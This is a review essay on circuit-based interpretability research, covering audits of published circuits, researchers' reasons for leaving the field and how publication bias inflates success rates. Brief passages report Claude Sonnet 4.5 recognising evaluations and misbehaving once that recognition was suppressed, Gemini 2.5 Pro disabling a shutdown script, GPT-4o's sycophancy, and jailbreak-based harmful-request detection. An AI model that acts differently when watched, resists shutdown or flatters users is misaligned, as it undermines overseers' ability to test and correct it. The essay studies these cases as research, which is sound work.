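Haklay and colleagues had an agent re-derive the published explanations of six circuits. The agent was given each circuit's components and ran its own experiments to work out what each one did. Two of the circuits were for the Mary-and-John task, in different models, and the others covered greater-than, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box. Another language model then compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The agent came fairly close to the human explanations but did not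 match them consistently. It did about as well as a simpler system that wrote its descriptions in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results.

Some disagreements pointed to faults in the published labels, as with the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M. In the LLaMA-7B circuit for the box task, 40 heads were labeled "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the object in the correct box and copy it. Over 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object their highest attention more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. The label may describe what the heads do as a group, but it doesn't describe many of them well individually.

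Agreement between the agent and the published account is also weak evidence that the account is right. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles from memory. It did not recognise the box task, yet it guessed a mechanism much like the published one without running any experiments. To test whether the agent used its experimental results, the team mixed scrambled data into them for the Mary-and-John task. Accuracy fell substantially when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory can't explain everything the agent did.

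Haklay and colleagues then tried a check that doesn't depend on human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The team used this to score how well the published groups sorted heads by interchangeability, on a scale from −1 to 1. These groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on the five tasks tested, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The researchers who labeled the heads had evidently found real similarities, but heads with the same label were often not much more interchangeable than heads with different labels.

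### Which circuits get audited

All seven studies started from existing claims or questions, and none could identify the behaviours that the original researchers tried to analyse and then dropped. An audit can expose a mislabelled head, an unnecessary connection or a badly filtered dataset if the original team published enough detail.

Auditors also favour familiar circuits. The greater-than task appears in six of the seven studies and the Mary-and-John task in five, partly because these circuits come with the prompts, code and precise claims that an audit needs. But researchers who document their work this thoroughly may also have been more careful, so less famous circuits could do worse. Familiar circuits are a particularly poor choice for testing AI auditors, because the expected answer may already be in their training data.

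## Why some researchers left or narrowed circuit research

Audits can't examine analyses that researchers started and dropped, but people who leave circuit research sometimes mention them when explaining why they left. A researcher may leave because attempts to explain a model failed, because the explanations worked but were of little use, or because a simpler method worked better. Of these reasons, only failed attempts are direct evidence about how interpretable models are.

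### Failed attempts at explanation

Daniel Tan worked on interpretability for about six months before announcing a change of direction in *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, around the end of 2024. The post mentions two disappointing attempts. In one, Tan and Jacob Drori tried to extend the feature circuits of Marks and colleagues with transcoders. They saw some promise, but Tan thought existing sparse autoencoders might be too poor to show anything useful about circuits. Udell's team reached much the same view after failing with that method. In the other, Tan looked for the circuits behind refusal in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and found little of interest.

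In the interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a study led by Andy Arditi, which found that a single direction in a model's internal space represents refusal. Tan notes that autoencoders trained on a model before its chat training do not capture this direction, so the tools may have been at fault. The direction gives a fairly simple description of refusal, but it is not a circuit and doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

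Tan concluded that the insides of models are too messy to explain simply. But Tan also admitted that the specific findings weren't very good, and blamed the slow progress partly on a lack of mentorship, poor self-management and low motivation. A more experienced team might have got further on both projects.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering during 2025 and explained why that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards that goal. Its ablation results were repeatedly hard to interpret because backup components compensated for the ones it removed, and sparse autoencoders kept leaving part of the model's activity unexplained. Larger autoencoders found new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, which suggests that the unexplained activity includes real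 parts of the computation.

The team's general view is that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Researchers have had success with the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics. In the interview, Nanda gave the example of a model saying that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The model may be recalling a fact, but it may also be reacting to the word "Jordan" alone, or favouring basketball because it is a common sport.

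This is a direct judgement about how interpretable models are, from people who had tried for years to interpret them. However, the team does not say how many attempts failed, and it says this judgement was not the deciding reason for the change of direction.

### Simpler methods and unneeded explanations

Much of Google DeepMind's case concerns usefulness. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal values. The hard part was recognising harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the classifiers' training data.

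The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers limited to about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

This result is weak evidence about whether the model is interpretable. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single basic concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. Or the model may represent the concept and the autoencoder missed it. The probe does better than the autoencoder in either case, because it needs only some combination of values that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

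The autoencoders did help the team notice misleading patterns in its data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simpler methods on that kind of task. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda still recommended autoencoders for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but said that simpler tools work better for detecting or changing a concept the researcher already has in mind.

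Nanda's favourite example was a problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt describing a test and on one describing a real conversation, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers did this without finding a circuit or working out in detail how the model recognises tests.

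In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they clarified this in the prompt, the behaviour stopped, and they ended the investigation. Nobody had a reason to try a circuit analysis, so this case doesn't show whether one would have succeeded.

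Tan also had reasons besides failure. Tan wanted to know about models' goals and beliefs, and cared about a circuit for modular addition only if its lessons applied to those questions. Behavioural experiments seemed more informative to Tan. One example was work on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. Researchers can show this without looking inside the model.

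### A critic's list of disappointments

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) makes a broader case against the field. Hendrycks had criticised it for years, so the essay is not a retrospective by someone who left. It describes five lines of work that disappointed for different reasons.

| Work | Problem reported | Reason it supports |
|---|---|---|
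| Images generated to show what excites a neuron | Neurons often respond to several unrelated things | Explanation failed |
| Maps of the parts of an input that matter most | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model | Explanation failed |
| A neuron in BERT, an early language model | Its apparent meaning vanished on a different dataset | Explanation failed |
| The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla | Months of work gave a partial explanation that weakened when the format changed | Explanation partly failed, at high cost |
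| Sparse autoencoders | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent | Simpler method did better |

All five cases are published, and only the Chinchilla one is a circuit analysis. They can't give a failure rate because they were chosen to support an argument. The essay also opens by saying that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability in March 2025, but the team had announced only that it was deprioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders.

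Hendrycks and Hiscott also make a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the list. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, where much of the risk arises.

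This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which doesn't have to account for everything else in the weights. But the point about unusual cases applies there too. The Mary-and-John circuit didn't show that GPT-2 small would nearly always fail when the object was "the keys".

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Hendrycks helped develop it, and the essay applies a much gentler standard to it than to the methods on the list.

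### The case for continuing

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts responds to several kinds of sceptic. He tells those who think interpretability is impossible that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He answers those who think it is useless by arguing that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

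Potts concedes that interpretability has no success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts would rely on behavioural tests for now, but would still fund interpretability for the long term because those tests will eventually stop being enough.

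However, complete access to a network doesn't guarantee understanding, even when the network is very small. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some of them read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. ARC's researchers more or less understood one of these with 32 parameters, which handles three numbers. Despite substantial effort, they could not fully explain one with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

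ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of the trained network's 16 neurons compute. Several track the largest number seen so far while ignoring one position, which helps to find the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 7, ignoring each number in turn leaves maximums of 9, 7 and 9, and the odd one out, 7, is the second-largest. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand on this principle, and it was right 99% of the time. But the researchers had not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. Their descriptions were also approximate, and they had not accounted for the errors, which grow for the more complex neurons.

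ARC's standard is far stricter than that of most circuit papers. ARC counts an explanation as adequate only if it can be used to calculate the network's accuracy about as precisely as testing random examples with the same computing power. A team with a looser standard could have published the five neurons as a circuit. The failure is therefore strong evidence against quick progress towards full understanding, but it doesn't show that partial explanations are rare.

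ARC responded by asking others to try. It thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, also defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), writing in a personal capacity. Gao argues that such understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems than a fix that works for unknown reasons.

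Gao's evidence is that circuits are getting simpler. Each attention head in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit has 64 channels, while the sparse transformers needed only about half a dozen channels and neurons in total for behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is awkward because OpenAI trained the sparse transformers to be interpretable, whereas GPT-2 small is an ordinary model.

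Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation the researchers can devise, which Gao thinks leaves plenty of room to measure progress. One critic replied that full understanding may be unattainable, because no one could ever rule out a hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes an explanation wrong. The two sides agree more about the current evidence than about what to do next. Google DeepMind's team does not want work on full reverse-engineering to stop, and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

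### Few published circuits and few findable ones

Tan's best-known argument, based on the published record, is that if the methods worked well, researchers should by then have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters. Instead, Tan wrote, the Mary-and-John circuit was still the most interesting one found in any language model.

The number of published circuits depends on more than how easy they are to find:

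published circuits = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes written up

Suppose there are ten published circuits. They could come from 200 attempts with a 5% success rate or 20 attempts with a 50% success rate, if every success was published. They could also come from 200 attempts with a 50% success rate, if only a tenth of the successes were published. Tan's conclusion follows only if few circuits are published mainly because few attempts succeed.

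Some evidence suggests that researchers attempted few circuit analyses. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity. That work would yield few circuits even if there were many to find. Redwood Research had asked the public to suggest behaviours because it was considering a large expansion of its circuit work, but the survey by Rai and colleagues lists only seven behaviours from all groups up to 2024. The list would be equally short whether the expansion failed or never began.

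Successful circuit analyses also go unpublished when writing them up brings little reward. According to Gao, a circuit that passes stricter tests may look no more impressive than earlier ones, so nobody wants to write the paper. An April 2024 update from Google DeepMind included replications and negative results that did not meet the team's standard for a paper, and the comparison with linear probes was also published informally. A student with a sound but routine circuit may have no similar place to publish it.

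This explains a shortage of routine circuits better than a shortage of interesting ones. Anyone who found a striking circuit in a popular open model would have had good reason to publish it. By Nanda's estimate, the field had grown to a couple of hundred people. So Tan's argument is decent evidence that interesting circuits were hard to find with the tools of 2024, but much weaker evidence that models contain few of them. About three months after the post, Lindsey and colleagues published their account of rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Arora and colleagues later traced the Dallas question through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

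Tan also undercounted the circuits claimed in large models. The only one Tan had seen in a model of at least 7 billion parameters came from edge pruning, a method that searches for a circuit by removing connections. But the Chinchilla study had appeared in 2023, and the survey by Rai and colleagues includes arithmetic circuits in Llama3-8B.

The number of new circuits will probably become an even poorer guide. Google DeepMind's team no longer considers tiny language models such as GPT-2 small a promising place to start, because findings from them may not apply to advanced models. It also recommends reviewing exploratory projects after about two weeks and dropping those that show no sign of working. If researchers follow this advice, a project like the one on factual recall might end within weeks and leave little to write up.

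### Who writes a retrospective

Retrospectives over-represent disappointment with circuit research because researchers who change course have a decision to explain, while satisfied researchers can simply publish their next circuit. Retrospectives also miss people who leave without a public explanation, and who may have had worse results than those who gave one.

The accounts are also less independent than they look. Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team, co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and ran the training programme in which Tan and Drori worked on transcoders. Their agreement that autoencoders were disappointing therefore partly reflects the experience of one circle of researchers.

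## How selection changes estimates of how much of a model is understood

Tan judged circuit research by how few circuits it had produced, while Nanda's team at Google DeepMind judged it partly by how much of a model's activity its tools left unexplained. Both estimate how much researchers understand, but as shares of different things, and selection distorts them differently.

### Four percentages

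| Share of what | Example | Where selection can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a known circuit | No figure, because nobody has a list of all behaviours | Choice of behaviours to try and of attempts to publish |
| Prompts that a method can explain | About a quarter, for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Choice of prompts, and the standard for success |
| One component's work | 77% of the direct effect of head L10H7 in GPT-2 small | Choice of component |
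| A whole model's performance, kept when an interpretable substitute takes over | 50% of selected next-token predictions, for an 18-layer model | Choice of model, substitute, text and baseline |

Estimates of how much of a single model is understood can differ greatly depending on what is measured. Suppose a model has ten behaviours, and one of them, finishing common phrases, accounts for its output on 90% of prompts. A researcher who explained only that behaviour would have explained 10% of the behaviours and 90% of the prompts. A substitute for the model built from this explanation could still perform badly, because small errors in each layer add up.

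Multiplying the percentages together would not give a valid estimate either. The result, 19% (a quarter of prompts times 77% of a component), would combine a subjective judgement about a commercial model with a measurement of one unusually clean attention head in GPT-2 small.

### Performance kept by a substitute

To estimate how much of a whole model is understood, researchers replace some of its internal activity with a more interpretable version and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They usually average this measure over ordinary text, so whole-model estimates leave the least room for choosing easy behaviours.

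In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers passed the activity at one layer of GPT-4 through an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Greenblatt had preferred this measure, equivalent training compute, for whole models. It makes the damage look much worse than a percentage of loss recovered usually does.

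*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports newer figures for nine open models, whose loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24. A rise of 0.08 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 8% lower than before. Whether this is a lot depends on what it is compared with, so the table gives two comparisons for three of the models, calculated from the study's losses. In the table, random guessing means giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

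| Model | Loss | Loss with autoencoder | Improvement over random guessing kept | Advantage over a smaller model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 3.298 | 99% | 86% (over Pythia-160M) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 3.205 | 97% | −7% (over Pythia-1.4B) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 2.965 | 99% | 64% (over Gemma-2-2B) |

Pythia-6.9B keeps almost all of its performance after the substitution by the first comparison, but by the second it loses slightly more than its entire advantage over a model about a fifth of its size. Nanda had suggested a comparison of the second kind.

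The Pythia-6.9B result may reflect a poor autoencoder rather than a model that is unusually hard to understand. In a second version of the test, the study removed one dominant direction from the activity before passing it through the autoencoder, then added it back afterwards. This reduced the damage by only 11% for Pythia-6.9B but by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the autoencoder caused much of the damage at least for Qwen.

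A good autoencoder score would not show that anyone understands the model. The autoencoder re-expresses the activations at one point in the model as features, but the original attention heads and MLPs still do the computation. Every feature also counts towards the score, even if nobody can say what it means.

Replacement models are a harder test because their features replace the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues got the 50% in the first table without error nodes, on tokens filtered by the original model's accuracy and confidence. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gave about 50% for full replacement, but described it as a share of prompts from a public dataset and did not mention the filter. Including easy tokens would probably raise the percentage, and including tokens that the original model got wrong might lower it, so nobody can convert the 50% into a figure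 for all text.

Newer work has mostly reported how much of an attribution graph runs through features. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, each with about 1.2 million features. Their best one left 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. On 100 prompts, its graphs averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for the stricter replacement score. These scores are averages, unlike Anthropic's for the "telephone" prompt, but they still measure shares of influence in a graph. A replacement score of 0.62 doesn't mean that the substitute keeps 62% of Qwen's performance.

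Three details affect how to read these numbers:

- Zhuo and colleagues excluded prompts whose answer had already appeared in the text. This avoids trivial predictions, but it also removes copying, one of the cases where attribution graphs give no insight.
- The 27% is an average over layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder move features between layers lowered the figure for those middle layers by less than two points.
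- An older design had the second-best replacement score even though it reproduced the MLPs least accurately. It used 452 active features per token instead of 360, which gave influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

Larger transcoders should reduce the unexplained share, but slowly. In this study, doubling the number of features reduced it by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features. This is a rough extrapolation, because the researchers tested only a fourfold range of sizes.

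Accurate reconstruction may also be the wrong target. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, distinguish reconstruction, which is how closely a substitute reproduces the MLPs' outputs, from replacement, which is how closely the whole substituted model's token predictions match the original's. (They nevertheless class the "replacement score" as a measure of reconstruction.) They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a simple correction to the output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of transcoder-based models, even though its reconstruction was generally worse. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the original's predictions, but it still shows that a substitute can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

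They also found that many transcoder features depend on the training run. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 of the 32,000 features in one transcoder had a close match in a second run, compared with only 22,000 of the million features in a larger transcoder. The features that did not correspond to single neurons were the least stable, although some captured real patterns that neurons missed, such as particular pairs of words. A count of labelled features therefore depends partly on what one training run happened to produce, as well as on what is in the model.

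### The effect of unpublished failures

Selection does more damage to the first two percentages, the shares of behaviours and of prompts. The effect of unpublished failures is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers make N attempts and a share s of them succeed. They publish successes with probability a and failures with probability b. On average, the record will contain sNa successes and (1 − s)Nb failures, so the share of published attempts that succeeded is

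sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If 25 of 100 attempts succeed, and researchers publish 80% of successes and 5% of failures, readers see 20 successes and an average of 3.75 failures. The published success rate is then 20/23.75, or 84%, although the true rate is 25%.

The 80% and 5% are invented, because nobody seems to have measured these probabilities for circuit research. The 25% comes from Anthropic's estimate for prompts, and there is no reason to think it applies to other methods.

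Only the ratio of a to b affects the result, as the formula shows more clearly in terms of odds:

published odds of success = true odds × (a / b)

In the example, the true odds of success are 1 to 3 and a success is 16 times as likely to be published as a failure, so the published odds are 16 to 3. If researchers published 1% of successes and 1% of failures, the published record would be tiny but unbiased. The next table gives the published success rate for other values.

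| True success rate | Successes 4 times as likely to appear | 16 times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 25% | 57% | 84% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

A strong bias makes fields with quite different success rates look alike. In the last column, the published success rates of a method that works a quarter of the time and one that works half the time differ by only about three percentage points. A reader who knew the ratio could calculate the true rate from the published one, but a small error in the published rate would cause a large error in the estimate.

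The formula assumes that every attempt is clearly a success or a failure. But a team can present a disappointing result as a partial success, as the Llama-2 team arguably did in its abstract. Such a result is counted as a success instead of a failure, so it biases the record more than an unpublished failure would.

### The effect of untried behaviours

Publishing every attempt would not reveal anything about the behaviours that researchers never tried to explain. Suppose they have attempted only the easiest tenth of all behaviours and explained a quarter of those, which is 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5%, of the total. The share they could explain would then be anywhere from 2.5%, if they would fail on the other 90% of behaviours, to 92.5%, if they would succeed on all of them.

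More generally, if researchers have tried a share c of behaviours and succeeded on a share s of those, the overall share lies between

cs and cs + (1 − c)

The two limits are 1 − c apart, whatever the success rate. If researchers explained every behaviour in the easiest tenth, the limits would move to 10% and 100%, which are still 90 percentage points apart.

The upper limit of 92.5% looks absurdly high if the untried behaviours really are harder. It falls to 25% if we assume that researchers would do no better on them than on the easy tenth. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tried those behaviours, and researchers have misjudged difficulty before, as Anthropic's team did with tiny networks for recognising digits.

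The two biases can occur together. With the invented numbers above, the published record would show an 84% success rate while researchers had explained only 2.5% of all behaviours.

A fairly small random sample would narrow the range much more than further work on behaviours chosen because they looked easy, where even the hundredth circuit would barely change the limits. Suppose researchers drew 30 behaviours at random from the full set and explained six of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for the overall share would then run from about 10% to 37%.

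### Random samples, stated totals and registered plans

Räuker and colleagues proposed that researchers test methods on tasks drawn at random or chosen adversarially. For example, researchers studying a circuit could explain randomly drawn neurons within it, or look for circuits behind randomly drawn subtasks. If the method worked only in limited cases, they should say so.

Testing a method on a random sample of tasks gives an estimate of how often it works. Testing it on adversarial tasks, chosen to find the cases where it fails worst, is more useful for safety but can't provide an average. If a paper reported success on 20% of adversarial tasks, readers who took that as the method's general success rate would underestimate how often it works.

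Behaviours are hard to sample at random, mainly because nobody has a complete list of them. The thousands of groups that Marks and colleagues formed automatically could serve as a provisional list, but a different way of grouping the text would produce different behaviours. A list based on ordinary text would also contain mostly mundane predictions and hardly any of the rare behaviours that matter most for safety, so researchers could sample common and rare behaviours separately. Prompts are much easier to sample, since anyone can draw random positions from a large collection of text.

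Stating the number of attempts takes almost no effort, but readers also need the details that Anthropic's one-quarter estimate lacked. They need to know the time limit for each attempt too, because a researcher who can't explain a behaviour in a day may be able to explain it in a month.

Registering plans in advance stops researchers from changing the definition of success after seeing the results. A public register would also list projects that never led to a paper, so outsiders could count them. Nobody can specify the parts of an unknown mechanism beforehand, but a team can name the behaviour, set a deadline and fix the tests a circuit has to pass. Mahale and the Mamba-2 study both registered their main analyses, so registration is evidently practical, but neither could correct for the behaviours that other people had abandoned.

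Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete sections of a dataset and reporting the negative cases. They also propose a shared platform for replications, partial results and failures that don't fit into papers. This would mainly increase b, the probability that a failure appears. They warn that a study could pass a checklist and look more rigorous than it is, and they acknowledge that the platform would need active users.

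### A study that reported its failure

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) is a good example of reporting failures alongside successes. Xu tested whether heads that tend to focus sharply on the same inputs form a circuit. Xu grouped heads statistically, ablated the most promising group, and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. A group passed if removing it raised the loss and lowered both accuracy and the correct token's logit, with at least one of these effects well outside the range for random groups.

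| Model | Text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B | Artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B | Natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B | Natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | Pass |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | Fail |

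Xu found a group of attention heads in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. Removing the group improved predictions on the inputs where Xu had found it, and improved them even more on other inputs. Yet the statistical pattern that led to the group had looked real because it matched known types of head three standard deviations better than random divisions of the data did, so a paper that relied only on the statistics could have reported a circuit.

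Xu argues that four successes and a clear failure are better evidence than five successes would have been. Xu is partly right, because the failure shows that the test can reject a plausible group. But four out of five isn't a general success rate. For each test, Xu chose the group that scored best on size, separation from other heads and agreement with known head types. The tests also omit one of the six combinations of model and text, OLMoE on artificial sequences. And passing shows only that a group is necessary for the model's performance, which is far short of explaining the mechanism.

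The fourth row also shows why it helps to register the measure of success in advance. The loss rose by only 0.05, but the correct token's logit fell by 3.00. Xu recommends treating the logit as the main indicator because it was the most stable measure in these tests. That may be good advice, but Xu based it on the same results that it helps to interpret. A second study could test the rule by adopting it before collecting results.

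### Detecting selection afterwards

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that auditors usually can't detect cherry-picking in finished work, though the study covered counterfactual explanations rather than circuit analyses. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". Several such statements can be true at once, so a lender might mention income and leave out that changing the applicant's gender would also have got them the loan.

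The researchers simulated a provider who avoids explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. They first gave the auditor the code, the model, the random seeds and the provider's stated rule for choosing an explanation. When the stated rule was to pick the explanation closest to the person's actual data, the auditor could catch the provider, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest. When the rule was to change as few features as possible, the auditor found no evidence against the provider in the first ten cases, but found it in eight of the first 100.

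Detection was harder when the auditor didn't know the random seeds. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted procedure scored better than the honest one on the average number of features changed, so a worse score was not a reliable sign of cherry-picking. Even an exact reproduction shows only that the stated procedure can produce the reported explanation. The provider may have tried other procedures without reporting them.

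That last point applies fully to circuits. Rerunning a team's code can confirm its circuit, but can't reveal how many searches or behaviours the team abandoned. Circuit researchers can choose among many reasonable settings, as Mahale's thousands of analyses showed. The numbers don't apply to circuits, because Hinns and colleagues used a table of personal data and a random forest, a much simpler type of model than a transformer. The provider in their study was also deliberately hiding something, whereas most circuit researchers are probably moving on from projects that didn't work.

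Testing a circuit on new or altered prompts can still reveal an inflated score or a shortcut, but a sound circuit for an easy behaviour will pass all of these tests.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend restricting choices beforehand, for instance by declaring the random seeds or averaging over several. For open models, outsiders can go further and draw their own random sample of behaviours or prompts. Studying a sample of whole behaviours would take years of work. Google DeepMind spent six or seven person-months on factual recall before giving up, and 30 attempts of that length would take at least 15 person-years. Prompts take far less time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained user can get the overall picture from a successful attribution graph in an hour or two, so with a two-hour limit, 100 randomly drawn prompts would take about 200 hours.
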